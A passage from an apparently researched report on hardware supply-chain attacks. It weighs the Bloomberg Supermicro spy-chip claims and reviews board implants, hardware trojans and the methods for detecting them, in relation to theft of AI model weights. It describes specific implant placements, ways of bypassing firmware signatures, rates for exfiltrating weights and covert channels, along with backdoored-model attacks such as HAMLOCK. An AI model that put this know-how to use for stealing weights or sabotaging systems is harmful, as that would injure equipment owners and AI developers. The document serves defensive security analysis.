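None of the four claimed to have examined a chip himself, an objection that the technology site Wccftech also raised. But some of their statements are weaker than others. Mott heard about the chips the month Bloomberg published its first article, and Pixel Envy plausibly suggests that Mott's colleague was just describing the article. Kumar's briefing took place three years earlier, so it can't have repeated press reports. Janke's account would be the most important if confirmed, because it would mean that altered boards exist and that laboratories have examined them.

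The accounts of executives who received warnings do little to settle whether the implants existed. None of the eleven organizations said it had found an altered board. Some complained that the FBI had given them too little information to look for one, but there may also have been no altered boards to find.

Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and repeated that no US agency had ever contacted it about these investigations. It also quoted the NSA, which stood by its 2018 comments. The NSA said it could not confirm that the newly alleged incident, or the official response Bloomberg described, had taken place.

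Specialists were divided. Bruce Schneier had dismissed the 2018 report because no photograph of a chip had appeared, but he took the new one more seriously and drew attention to Quinn's briefing in particular (Schneier, 2021, *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*). Matt Tait, a security researcher then at the University of Texas, thought Bloomberg should not have published such a large claim on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" without documents (quoted in Hackett, 2021, *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*). Hackett noted that the new article gave no new evidence about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned them only to say that they had asked for a retraction.

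### The record since then

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, called the 2018 story "100 percent a lie" and asked Bloomberg to retract it. MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain* (2018) reported that the heads of Supermicro and Amazon's cloud business soon asked for a retraction too. Bloomberg has not retracted the story. A source told Menn in December 2018 that Supermicro was still reviewing its legal options, but there is no public sign that it ever sued Bloomberg over either article.

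By late 2026, no government had published a finding that confirmed or refuted the implants' existence, and nobody had publicly shown a recovered implant. The 2026 prosecutions of people associated with Supermicro concern smuggling and are not evidence for or against the implants.

Supermicro's decision not to sue Bloomberg is weak evidence for either side. An American public company has to meet a high standard to win a libel case against a news organization, and a trial would have let Bloomberg demand Supermicro's internal records. Bloomberg's refusal to retract the story is also weak evidence, because it shows only that its editors trust their sources. The lack of a publicly known altered board is stronger evidence against the story. Bloomberg described such boards at almost 30 companies, old Supermicro boards are cheap and easy to buy, and many engineers, technicians and resellers had a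 reason to look for an altered one after October 2018.

### Investors and buyers

Supermicro's share price fell about 41% on the day of the first report. DCD says the price "quickly returned", but Business Insider reported that in December it was still below its earlier level. Nasdaq had delisted the company in late August, before the report, for failing to file its financial reports on time, although its business was growing. Devoncroft Partners' *AWS Categorically Denies Bloomberg Report Citing Elemental / Super Micro Security Issue* (2018) put its revenue for the quarter ending in June at about $990 million, up 38% on the year before.

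DCD reports that Supermicro moved manufacturing out of China in response to customers' concerns, though it continued to deny the story. The move matters to buyers who fear coerced subcontractors, whether or not the implants existed.

Few customers seem to have left because of the report. Apple and Amazon had already ended or reduced their dealings with Supermicro, and both disputed Bloomberg's explanation of why. Intel, the Pentagon and NASA continued to buy from the company, according to Pixel Envy, which takes this as a sign that they weren't alarmed. CCDCOE's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-affiliated research center, adds that US agencies reportedly bought the equipment for unclassified purposes, which they might have done whether or not they had suspicions. Supermicro later became one of the main sellers of AI servers, so buyers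 with much to lose evidently accepted the denials or thought the risk acceptable.

### Four explanations

Bloomberg may have been right and the companies and officials wrong, which would explain why so many people in different organizations described added chips to the same reporters, and why executives remembered government warnings. Secrecy could explain the FBI's silence, but not why Apple and Amazon issued detailed statements that former employees could have contradicted and regulators could have punished if false, when they could have simply declined to comment. Nor is there a good reason why every altered board would have stayed hidden for so long.

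Alternatively, there may have been a smaller operation. US counterintelligence may have found extra chips on a few boards bound for a few targets, kept the boards, and quietly warned some companies. Kumar, Quinn and Janke could then all be right, the auditors would have found nothing, and Apple and Amazon could deny everything honestly. But the most detailed part of the 2018 article, its account of the discoveries at Elemental and Apple, would have to be false, even though Bloomberg said its sources included insiders at Apple and Amazon. Joyce's statement would also be hard to explain, unless the operation was so secret that a senior NSA official with his responsibilities did not know of it.

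Tait theorizes that the story of the chips began as a firmware incident and became one about hardware as people retold it. Attackers did compromise Supermicro's update website in 2015, and customers could download malicious firmware for their network cards, according to Softpedia's *Update portal compromised, devices' firmware tampered with*. Facebook confirmed that industry partners had warned it that year about "malicious manipulation of software related to Supermicro hardware". It had some Supermicro servers in its laboratories and was removing them. Apple's infected driver dates from the same period.

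Firmware is stored in a chip, so someone retelling a story about malicious code in a chip can turn it into one about a malicious chip. For example, Bloomberg wrote in 2021 that the Defense Department's servers sent data to China because of code hidden in their startup chips, but DCD's article on that report blamed "secret chips" on the boards. This confusion does not easily explain the sources who specifically described an additional component. A briefing on bad firmware is unlikely to have led an experienced security executive like Quinn to explain how attackers had designed a part into the board.

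Finally, sources may have repeated a hypothetical as if it had happened. Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware security teacher whom Bloomberg quoted in 2018, raised this possibility. He had explained to Robertson how an implant could work in theory, and was surprised when the article presented the same details as confirmed by other sources. When Robertson asked him what a signal coupler looked like, he sent a link to one in a parts catalog, and the article's pictures showed a similar part. The reported 2014 intelligence that China was planning such an operation could also have turned into a claim that it had succeeded. This explanation accounts for the lack of specimens better than the others do, but it is wrong if Janke's two companies really did examine tampered boards. It also makes the FBI's reported warnings to eleven organizations look careless.

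These explanations can overlap. Most likely, someone compromised Supermicro's firmware or updates, and officials also warned about added chips, though the factual basis for those warnings remains unknown. The 2018 article's central claim, that Apple and Amazon found implants in their own servers, is probably false. It is still unknown whether anyone put a chip on a few Supermicro boards, and the public evidence for it is too weak to base plans on. The doubts about these boards also have little bearing on whether the attack is feasible, which researchers can test without knowing what happened in 2015.

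### Evidence that would settle it

An altered board would be the best evidence, but only if investigators had its serial number and a record of everyone who had held it, because somebody could solder a strange chip onto an old board today. They would also need to compare it with a clean board of the same revision and test what the extra part does, since an unexplained circuit may have been added only to commit fraud, as in the fake Cisco switches.

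The board could also show when the tampering happened. If the added chip used internal tracks that the clean version lacked, someone must have altered the layout before the bare board was made, as Quinn's description implies. Other boards from the same production run would probably have these tracks too, even if the attackers fitted the chip to only a few. A part attached to the surface of an otherwise standard board could have been added at any later point, including in transit.

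Several existing documents would help show whether the implants existed, even if no one produces an altered board. Amazon could publish the one outside review of Elemental that it says it commissioned, which would let readers directly check the starting point of Bloomberg's story. The US government could release the slides from its warnings to companies, or let Janke's two firms describe the boards they examined. A declassified FBI file would be even more useful if it recorded whether agents had an altered board or only a report of one.

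## How much a small implant on a circuit board can do

Whatever happened to Supermicro's boards, researchers have since shown that a part with only a few connections can take over network equipment or a server's BMC. The two best-known public demonstrations used cheap, ordinary components. Neither involved an AI server, and the success of both depended heavily on where the part was placed on the board.

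### Why position matters more than size

Krebs on Security (2018) pointed out that a motherboard can contain hundreds of chips, and that a single bad one can compromise the whole product. But most positions on a board are useless to a spy. A chip on the wire to a status light, for example, can only turn the light on and off.

The line between a controller and its flash memory is far more useful to an attacker. When a BMC starts, it reads its firmware over this line and runs what arrives. An implant there only has to change a little of the firmware on the way past, so that the BMC runs a few commands for the attacker. The BMC then carries out the rest of the attack with its own processor, memory and network port, so the implant doesn't need to hold a large spying program or any logic for dealing with the rest of the server.

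According to *Modchips of the State*, a 2018 conference talk by the security researcher Trammell Hudson, a BMC can typically present a fake USB drive to the main machine and is often connected to the main memory and to the flash chip that holds the main processor's startup firmware.

### Hudson's test on a management controller

Hudson gave his talk two months after Bloomberg's first report. He didn't know whether the report was true, but its illustration showed the chip exactly where he would have put one. For his test, he replaced a small resistor on the data line between a BMC and its flash memory with a slightly larger part wired to a programmable chip.

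Like a resistor, the implant had only two connections, whereas a device normally needs at least six to communicate with flash memory. It had no power supply. It also could not read the BMC's requests, so it had to infer its position in the firmware from the data passing through. It could only interrupt the line, which could change a 1 to a 0 but not a 0 to a 1. Blank flash memory reads as all 1s, so the implant could still write any data into the blank space. It added a short script to the area that stores the BMC's settings, and the BMC ran the script as it started.

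The implant worked about one time in eight on real hardware, and two times in three in Hudson's live demonstration, which used a simulated BMC. A failed attempt usually didn't crash the machine, which he thought would help hide the implant. If every restart has an independent one-in-eight chance, the implant has about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in ten restarts. But a BMC may run for months between restarts, so the attacker might wait a long time.

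Hudson argued that the whole implant could be shrunk to the size of a resistor, because about 100 copies of a simple modern processor would fit in that space, but he did not build one that small. According to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*, he said shrinking it "would not have been a difficult task" for an adversary with some money. His test is strong evidence that such an implant can change firmware in transit, but weaker evidence that someone could make a reliable one that looks like a resistor.

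This kind of implant also defeats two common precautions. Reading the flash chip shows clean firmware, because the implant makes its change outside the chip, and replacing the chip leaves the implant in place.

Hudson found an easier way in on another manufacturer's server. Its BMC had a serial console, a text connection for engineers, that gave full control to anyone who pressed Enter, so an implant wired to it would only have to send keystrokes.

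### Elkins's altered firewall

In 2019, Monta Elkins of the security firm FoxGuard took over a Cisco ASA 5505, a small office firewall, through its serial port. He soldered a chip 5 millimeters square to the circuit board, just in front of the port, according to Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019). *Planting Tiny Spy Chips in Hardware Can Cost as Little as $200* (2019), an article by Wired's Andy Greenberg reposted by Nexus Decode, reports that when the firewall started, the chip posed as an administrator who had plugged in a computer. It triggered the password recovery feature and created a new administrator account. An outsider could then change the firewall's settings remotely.

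The chip came from a $2 hobbyist board. Elkins also used a $150 hot-air soldering tool and a $40 microscope, both reusable. Like the fake Cisco switches, the implant didn't take a state's resources to make, though these prices leave out the cost of getting hold of someone else's firewall.

Elkins picked this model because it was the cheapest he could find on eBay. He expected the method to work on any Cisco firewall with the same kind of password recovery. Cisco said it was investigating. A careful administrator might detect the attack by noticing an unfamiliar account. According to Boing Boing's *Proof-of-concept supply-chain poisoning* (2019), Elkins and Hudson both acknowledged that ordinary software attacks often give as much access, though not necessarily as stealthily.

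### How far signed firmware helps

*SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that better design could have prevented most of them. If the BMC verifies a digital signature on its firmware before running it, an implant can't change that firmware unnoticed, whatever the implant's size or location. Elkins's attack worked because the firewall trusted any device connected to its serial port.

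Game consoles are a good test of implants because their owners have a motive to add chips (to play pirated games) and unlimited time with the hardware. Hobbyists repeatedly broke the first two generations of Microsoft's Xbox with such chips. The third generation's main chip treats every signal from the rest of the board as untrusted, and as of 2024 Harrison and colleagues knew of no successful implant for that console.

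Hudson was less optimistic about signatures. His implant put its script in the area that holds a BMC's settings, which the manufacturer can't sign because the owner has to be able to change the settings. A BMC could protect that area with its own key or refuse to run anything stored there, but its designers have to anticipate the attack.

Firmware checks have to cover all the code. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) examined a Supermicro board sold with a root of trust for its BMC and found that the BMC verified only the first part of its firmware at startup. In January 2026, Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reported that a fix for one of the related flaws was incomplete.

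An implant on the line can also exploit a processor that reads the same firmware twice, by supplying the genuine copy for the signature check and an altered one to run. Researchers used *spispy*, a tool that stands in for a flash chip, to discover flaws of this general type, including in Intel's BootGuard startup protection.

A valid signature doesn't show that data is current, either. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the limit on PIN guesses in Windows laptops. The processor keeps its count of wrong guesses in flash memory, encrypted and protected against changes. A low-cost interposer can save an old copy of that record and put it back, even though it can't forge one. Newer laptops use a counter in the flash chip to prevent this. On an AMD laptop, the interposer blocked the counter's updates without the processor detecting it. The researchers could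 then find any four-digit PIN within 40 hours, instead of 69 days.

They had physical access to the laptops, whereas a spy would have no such access to a server after delivery. But an implant might similarly feed the server an old, properly signed version of its firmware with a known flaw. The flash chip's counters could also help prevent that, although Werling and colleagues found no product that used them this way.

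### How long a theft would take

After taking over a server, an attacker who wants the model still has to get it out. The time this takes is the number of weights *N*, times the bits per weight *b*, divided by the rate *r* at which data can leave:

$$t = \frac{N \times b}{r}$$

One trillion weights at one byte (eight bits) each take up 8 trillion bits, twice as many as in the earlier example with four-bit weights. The table compares these weights with a 32-byte encryption key.

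| Rate | One trillion weights | One key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 0.26 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | Less than 3 microseconds |
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | Less than 1 nanosecond |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the last rate as standard for links in AI clusters. An implant with its own weak radio might send data at a rate closer to the first two. It could send the weights much faster by taking over the BMC and using the server's own network ports. At 100 megabits per second, the theft would use only 1/8,000 of an 800-gigabit port's capacity, so the volume alone might not attract attention. A site that lets servers contact only approved addresses could still block the transfer.

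Even a complete record of the traffic can miss hidden data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes using passive fiber splitters to copy everything that enters or leaves a data center, so that an auditor can check it later. It adds a gateway because a sender could otherwise hide data in the timing of packets, in their headers or in the analog signal.

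### Attacks that need very few bits

An implant may be able to read an encryption key directly. Harrison and colleagues report that most TPMs don't encrypt their traffic with the processor by default, so someone with inexpensive equipment can read disk encryption keys off the wires between the two chips.

A short command may be enough to stop a machine. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) studied the control lines that set a processor's voltage on a common Supermicro board. They reached these lines through flaws in the BMC's software and showed that excessive voltage can permanently damage an Intel Xeon processor. They added no hardware, but an implant on the same lines could presumably send the same commands.

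Other sabotage involves no digital data. Harrison and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a resistor, a capacitor and a transistor to a fan's control circuit, and the fan shut off after running for a while. Signed firmware doesn't help against this because the implant doesn't interact with the firmware. A manufacturer could also make a copper track so thin that it eventually breaks.

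### What is different about AI hardware

The links that carry the most valuable data in an AI server are also the hardest to tap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how inspectors might monitor individual AI chips and concludes that tapping a GPU's connection to its memory or to other GPUs would be very difficult. These links carry terabytes per second, NVIDIA's design for them is proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the GPU. A spy would find it harder still, because the inspectors would have the owner's permission. Network cards and switches are easier to tap but reveal less about what each chip is doing.

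AI servers have more of the slower control lines than ordinary servers do. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* lists separate firmware for a GB200 tray's BMC, four programmable logic chips, a root of trust and several network cards. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists a second management controller in each tray, and the BlueField-3 network module has its own BMC too. A rack with 18 such trays probably has more than 50 management controllers, not counting those in its switches. Hudson also found that flaws in a power supply's firmware can let an attacker take over the BMC, and a Vera Rubin rack has 24 power supplies.

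An attacker thus has more positions to choose from, but NVIDIA signs the firmware packages for both controllers in the tray. Hudson's method would work only where the controller loads something without checking it. No one has publicly demonstrated a board implant taking over a current AI server.

An implant can be hidden in a cable or optical transceiver, where an inspection of the motherboard would miss it. A transceiver already has a power supply and a small controller, and technicians routinely replace failed ones. In *Reflecthernet*, Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026) built an implant for a copper network cable from just two diodes and two resistors. It has no power supply and transmits nothing. The attacker points a radio signal at the cable, and the implant changes how the cable reflects that signal as data passes. In an office, the researchers recovered nearly all the data from one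 direction of a 100-megabit link from 3 meters away.

This would not work on a GPU cluster's main links, which are thousands of times faster. The management network is a more plausible target because it uses slower copper connections. The management port on NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, for example, runs at one gigabit per second. The implant can force such a link down to 100 megabits per second, but software at either end can detect the change. The attacker also needs a high-end radio receiver within range, and encryption would hide the contents of the traffic.

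### Power, heat and signal quality

An implant that processes data needs electricity. Hudson's design had to draw its power from the data signal, which Harrison and colleagues consider tricky. Connecting to the board's power supply would allow a more capable implant but require more wiring. Granier and colleagues left out the power supply partly because a powered implant with its own transmitter is larger and easier to detect.

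Heat limits what a small implant can do. A resistor the size of the one Hudson replaced can typically dissipate about a tenth of a watt, whereas an 800-gigabit transceiver uses more than ten watts to handle its traffic. An implant that small could monitor a slow control line and change a few bits, but it could not copy or search all the traffic through a fast network port.

Fast connections are also sensitive to anything attached to them. Each lane of a modern GPU link carries more than 100 billion bits per second, and even a small added load can distort the signal. The link may then report errors or run slower, either of which could lead a technician to replace the altered part. An implant can disrupt slower connections too. Granier and colleagues needed the two resistors to keep their implant from short-circuiting the cable, and they warn that it might break the connection on a very long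 cable. A spy would therefore have a better chance on a slow line, such as the one between a BMC and its flash memory. However, the owner can block most changes there by buying equipment that verifies everything it loads.

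## Whether a malicious change inside a chip can be found

Equipment that verifies all its firmware depends on the chip that does the verifying. If someone altered that chip's circuit before fabrication, the chip could accept firmware it should reject. Researchers can often find such alterations, called hardware trojans, in small chips and in design files, but an AI company still has no practical way to check a finished GPU for one.

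### Trigger and payload

Most hardware trojans have a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a circuit that detects a particular condition, such as a rare input or a certain number of clock cycles. The payload does the damage, for example by leaking a key, corrupting a result or shutting down the chip. The chip works normally until the trigger fires.

Factories test a chip by feeding it many inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. This finds most manufacturing defects, because a defect usually affects many inputs. It is very unlikely to find a malicious change that activates only on a single 64-bit value. Each random test has a 1 in 2^64 chance of activating it, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. A machine that tried a billion random values per second would need 585 years on average.

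Recognizing a 64-bit value takes only about a hundred logic gates, the basic circuits that combine 0s and 1s. Those gates probably use fewer than a thousand transistors, out of the 336 billion in a Rubin GPU.

### The dopant-level trojan and A2

Much of the early detection research assumed that a trojan adds logic gates, which an inspector could see or detect from the extra power they use. Two later trojans showed that an attacker could succeed with much smaller changes to the chip.

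Chipmakers control how silicon conducts by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; the extended version of a 2013 paper) describes a trojan made by changing the dopants in existing transistors so that some circuits always give the same output. Because the change adds no gates and leaves the wiring alone, the researchers expected the trojan to pass close optical inspection and comparison with a clean chip, according to Threatpost's *researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans*. They applied the method to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered generator would produce keys that were much easier to guess, but its output would still pass standard tests of randomness.

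A trojan made by changing a chip's dopants can be detected with an electron microscope or an ion beam. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed this on a chip whose designers had used the same technique to hide its circuit from copiers. But the inspector has to image the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that good images of this layer cost about 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer. It concludes that finding dopant changes in a large modern chip is possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice.

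In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan presented A2, a trojan with an analog trigger. Each time a chosen wire in the chip switches between 0 and 1, a capacitor stores a little charge, which leaks away in normal use. If a program makes the wire switch rapidly enough, the capacitor fills up and changes a bit that controls privileges, giving the program full control of the processor. The researchers had a chip made with A2 inside, and the attack worked.

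A2 weakened the belief that a rare trigger needs a sizable circuit, because its trigger took up about as much space as one ordinary gate. It also showed a limit of the simulations engineers normally use, which treat a chip as 0s and 1s and leave out the slow build-up of charge. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) cites A2 as an example of how small a trojan can be.

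### Four ways to look for a trojan

Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, sort the detection methods into four groups.

| Method | What it needs | Strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking design files | The chip's code, list of gates or layout | Finds malicious logic before fabrication | Changes at the foundry |
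| Electrical and power measurement | Measurements from clean chips | Quick, and leaves the chip intact | Small trojans and functions that the test doesn't run |
| Sensors on the chip | The designer's cooperation | Can monitor the chip in service | Trojans that avoid or disable the sensors |
| Imaging against the layout | The layout and a chip to destroy | Gives direct evidence of a changed circuit | Changes that look the same in the image |

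An AI company that buys GPUs has neither the design files nor the layout, so it can't use the first or last method without NVIDIA's help. It also can't add sensors to a finished chip. That leaves measurement, which works poorly on large chips because their normal activity masks a small trojan. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, measurements of this kind can typically detect a trojan only if it is at least one ten-thousandth the size of the whole design. In a Rubin GPU, that would be about 34 million transistors. The estimate is from 2015, and a tester may do better by activating one part of the chip at a time, but a trigger needs only a thousand or so transistors.

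A foundry that adds a trojan can also alter the sensor meant to detect it, so that the sensor never raises an alarm. Sensors are more useful against a dishonest supplier of one block in the design, who may not control the rest of the chip. Aging and temperature changes can also affect a sensor's readings and may cause false alarms.

### A test of power measurement

Thummala and colleagues also tested a cheap method for screening chips on delivery. They ran an encryption program on a small Atmel microcontroller and recorded the chip's power use over each run. They trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of the clean program, so training required no examples of tampering, and then used it to score recordings of a tampered program.

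With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of clean recordings, the network flagged 93.2% of the tampered ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, it flagged 97.1%. The tampered program combined four malicious changes, and the team also tested each one separately. At the 1% setting, the results were very uneven:

- The network flagged every recording of a program with extra code that a particular input byte would trigger.
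- It flagged 99.8% of recordings when the program had an added delay.
- It flagged 52.6% when the program changed one bit of the encrypted output.
- It flagged none when the program had a hidden command that revealed a secret, because the test never used that command.

The last result is the most important for trojans, because attackers design them to stay inactive during tests. The network probably got its perfect score for the triggered code by detecting some difference between the two programs other than the trigger firing, which would have happened in only about one run in 256 if the input bytes were random.

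Thummala and colleagues simulated all the tampering in firmware, without changing the chip's circuit. All the recordings came from one microcontroller in one session, so the study doesn't measure how well the method works despite normal differences between chips, which can hide a small trojan. The 93.2% is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a trojan in a GPU. The method is more promising for the use the team proposes, which is quickly choosing which cheap control chips deserve a closer look.

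### AI tools that read chip designs

Before fabrication, the designer can search for malicious logic directly, and much recent work uses AI for this. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to classify each wire in a design as clean or part of a trojan, based on how it connects to the gates around it. On 16 public test designs, the network correctly identified on average 98.5% of the trojan wires and 98.1% of the clean ones. The training data excluded closely related designs, which makes the test fairer than many earlier ones.

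At that average rate, a design with a million clean wires would produce almost 19,000 false alarms. The rate was 0.3% or lower in the larger test designs, but even those are tiny compared with a GPU. Real attackers also have no reason to build trojans that resemble the public examples.

Other tools use language models. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses one to locate a trojan within the code that describes a chip. In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers engineers' security questions from a library of 28,221 papers and articles and can run free chip design software. To demonstrate it, they hid a trojan in a small part of an encryption circuit. After a sequence of three particular bytes, the trojan sent out the secret key one bit at a time on a status line. The assistant found unexplained memory elements in the design, reproduced the leak in a simulation, and used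 a formal verification tool to prove that the design could leak the key.

The Russian news site SecurityLab announced the end of hardware backdoors in the headline of Antipov (2026), *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ. Новый ИИ-инструмент выявляет их за считанные секунды*. The article is more careful and notes that the team that found the trojan had also planted it. The trojan was also fairly easy to trigger, since random inputs would set it off about six times in 100 million clock cycles. The verification tool checks only a limited number of cycles ahead, so it could miss a trojan that counts for months before acting.

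Attackers can also use language models. *TrojanGYM* (2026) uses one to insert trojans into chip designs and adapt the trojans in response to a detector. Better tools for reading designs should still help the designer more than the attacker, because the designer can run many of them on the same files before sending those files to the foundry. But they don't protect against a foundry that changes the layout afterwards.

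### The Bochum study

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in 2023, is the best public test of imaging. It compared four real chips with their layouts. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer generations of manufacturing technology, where a smaller number means finer features.

innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team secretly changed the layout files, because the researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips. The other team had to find where the chips no longer matched the files, without knowing what to look for or where.

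The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip. Most cells perform one logic operation, and filler cells take up the space between them. In each chip, the team made four cells look like additions and six look like replacements. The 40 changes across all the chips affected about 0.001% of the cells.

The other team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to see the cells, and took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the layout and cut out every cell. It looked for additions by searching the supposed filler cells for vias, small vertical connections that filler cells don't have, and for replacements by comparing each cell with another of the same type.

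| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area in mm² | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours at the microscope | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells in the 28-nanometer chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough to check by hand. Dust or debris caused 161 of them.

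Puschner told innovations-report that the results gave cause for "cautious optimism". The researchers thought a cleaner room, a better microscope and better software might reveal the changes they had missed.

Dorschel and colleagues tested this idea on the first team's published images. Their software recorded the exact position of every via and averaged many cells of the same type to remove noise. It found all the replaced cells, including the three that team had missed, and reduced the false alarms for replaced cells in the 28-nanometer chip from 343 to 91. It did much worse on the 65-nanometer chip, with more than 5,000 false alarms, because it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias.

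But the attackers in the first study chose their replacements at random. A clever attacker would choose cells that look alike, and Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometer chip that have different functions but the same pattern of vias. In most of these pairs, one cell passes its input on unchanged and the other reverses it. A sharper image of the vias can't tell the two cells apart, but imaging that also shows the dopants might, at a much higher cost.

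Researchers designed a demonstration trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. In the 28-nanometer version, swapping two cells made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They tested this in simulation and did not have the chip made. The trojan has no trigger and is always active, so a test that tried to run a forbidden operation would expose it.

A designer can leave easily confused cell types out of the chip, so that any swap produces a visible difference. For the 28-nanometer version of Ibex, this increased area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. The defense works only against an attacker who swaps standard cells. A foundry could get around it by also changing dopants or drawing its own circuits.

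### How long it would take to image a GPU

The 28-nanometer chip took 36 hours for 0.96 square millimeters. At that speed, an 800-square-millimeter GPU die would keep one microscope busy for

$$\frac{800}{0.96} \times 36 \approx 30{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

or about 3.4 years, and a Rubin GPU has two large dies. The real time would probably be longer because Rubin's 3-nanometer process has much finer features. Halving the width of each pixel to show them would quadruple the number of pixels. At the Bochum rate, the software would also flag about 300,000 clean cells on an 800-square-millimeter die, and a person would have to look at each one.

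More or faster microscopes would reduce the time needed. About 40 microscopes like the one in Bochum could finish in a month if each imaged a different part of the die. An inspector could also start with the parts where a small change would do the most damage, such as the circuits that check firmware signatures, though an attacker might expect this.

A foundry prints a chip's layout onto silicon through a set of patterned plates called masks, so a change to the masks appears in every chip made with them. Destroying one GPU to inspect it could therefore provide evidence about thousands of others, whereas opening one server reveals little about implants in the rest. A foundry could evade this check by making a second set of masks and using it only for a particular customer's chips, but that would be expensive, and it would be hard to keep track of who gets which chips.

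Methods that leave the chip intact could in theory check every unit, but Dorschel and colleagues consider them limited for now. X-ray imaging fine enough to show the circuit has so far needed a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging shows less detail.

### Layouts that resist changes

If finding a trojan is this slow, a designer might prefer to make one harder to insert. A foundry that wants to add logic needs free space on the chip and room for wires to connect it. The designer can lay out the chip to leave little of either.

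*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used commercial-grade design tools and 7-nanometer technology. Four teams with 23 chip designers in total tried to secure a set of layouts, and three experts tried to insert trojans into them. Secured layouts had to meet every timing and manufacturing rule, and neither side could use filler or spare cells as an easy solution. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

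The contest used much newer technology than the Bochum study, and its results suggest that a good layout can make an attack harder but not prevent it. The contest covered only attacks that add logic. An attacker who swaps one cell for another of the same size, or changes the dopants, needs no free space.

### Trojans in AI accelerators

Researchers have also designed trojans specifically for chips that run neural networks. One, described earlier, makes multiplying circuits wear out early. Three more recent ones target a model's answers or its weights, but all three involve hardware quite different from a data center GPU.

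*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack divided between the model and the chip. The attacker slightly changes the model's weights so that up to three artificial neurons give unusually high values when an image contains a chosen pattern, such as a small red square. On its own, the model still classifies the image correctly, so a scan of the model for backdoors finds nothing. One trojan in the chip detects the high values, and another changes the final answer. The attack succeeded every time on three of the four sets of test images.

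Amgain and colleagues call the trojan undetectable because it can add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. But they didn't try any hardware detection methods, so this remains an estimate. The attacker needs to change both the model's weights and the chip's design. Amgain and colleagues assume a custom chip in a small device and explicitly exclude GPUs. The method would be harder to apply to a GPU because it runs many models and may calculate the same neuron in a different place each time.

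*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes an attacker who controls the software that turns a neural network into a circuit for an FPGA, a type of programmable chip. The altered software adds a trojan with a counter to the last step of the network. In the most damaging version, the trojan activates on the fifth image and makes the network give the same answer from then on. Accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell from 84% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. The software's own check missed the trojan because it tests a single image and then resets the counter.

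The researchers demonstrated this on a small development board. A system that always gives the same answer would be easy to notice, but they point out that an attacker could choose a longer delay and a milder effect. The trojan increased the use of one kind of circuit element by up to 6.7%, a much larger increase than HAMLOCK's. The attack doesn't directly apply to NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA doesn't generate a new circuit for each customer's model. The general weakness could still affect a GPU, since its designers also rely on software to translate their code into a circuit.

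*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trojan that reads a model's weights from memory and hides one byte in the opening signal of each Wi-Fi transmission. The normal receiver doesn't detect the hidden bytes, but an attacker within Wi-Fi range can collect them. The channel carries about 3,105 bytes per second, enough to send the researchers' largest model (22 megabytes) in about two hours. The researchers say the trojan could work with any AI chip, but their prototype had no AI chip and received the weights from outside.

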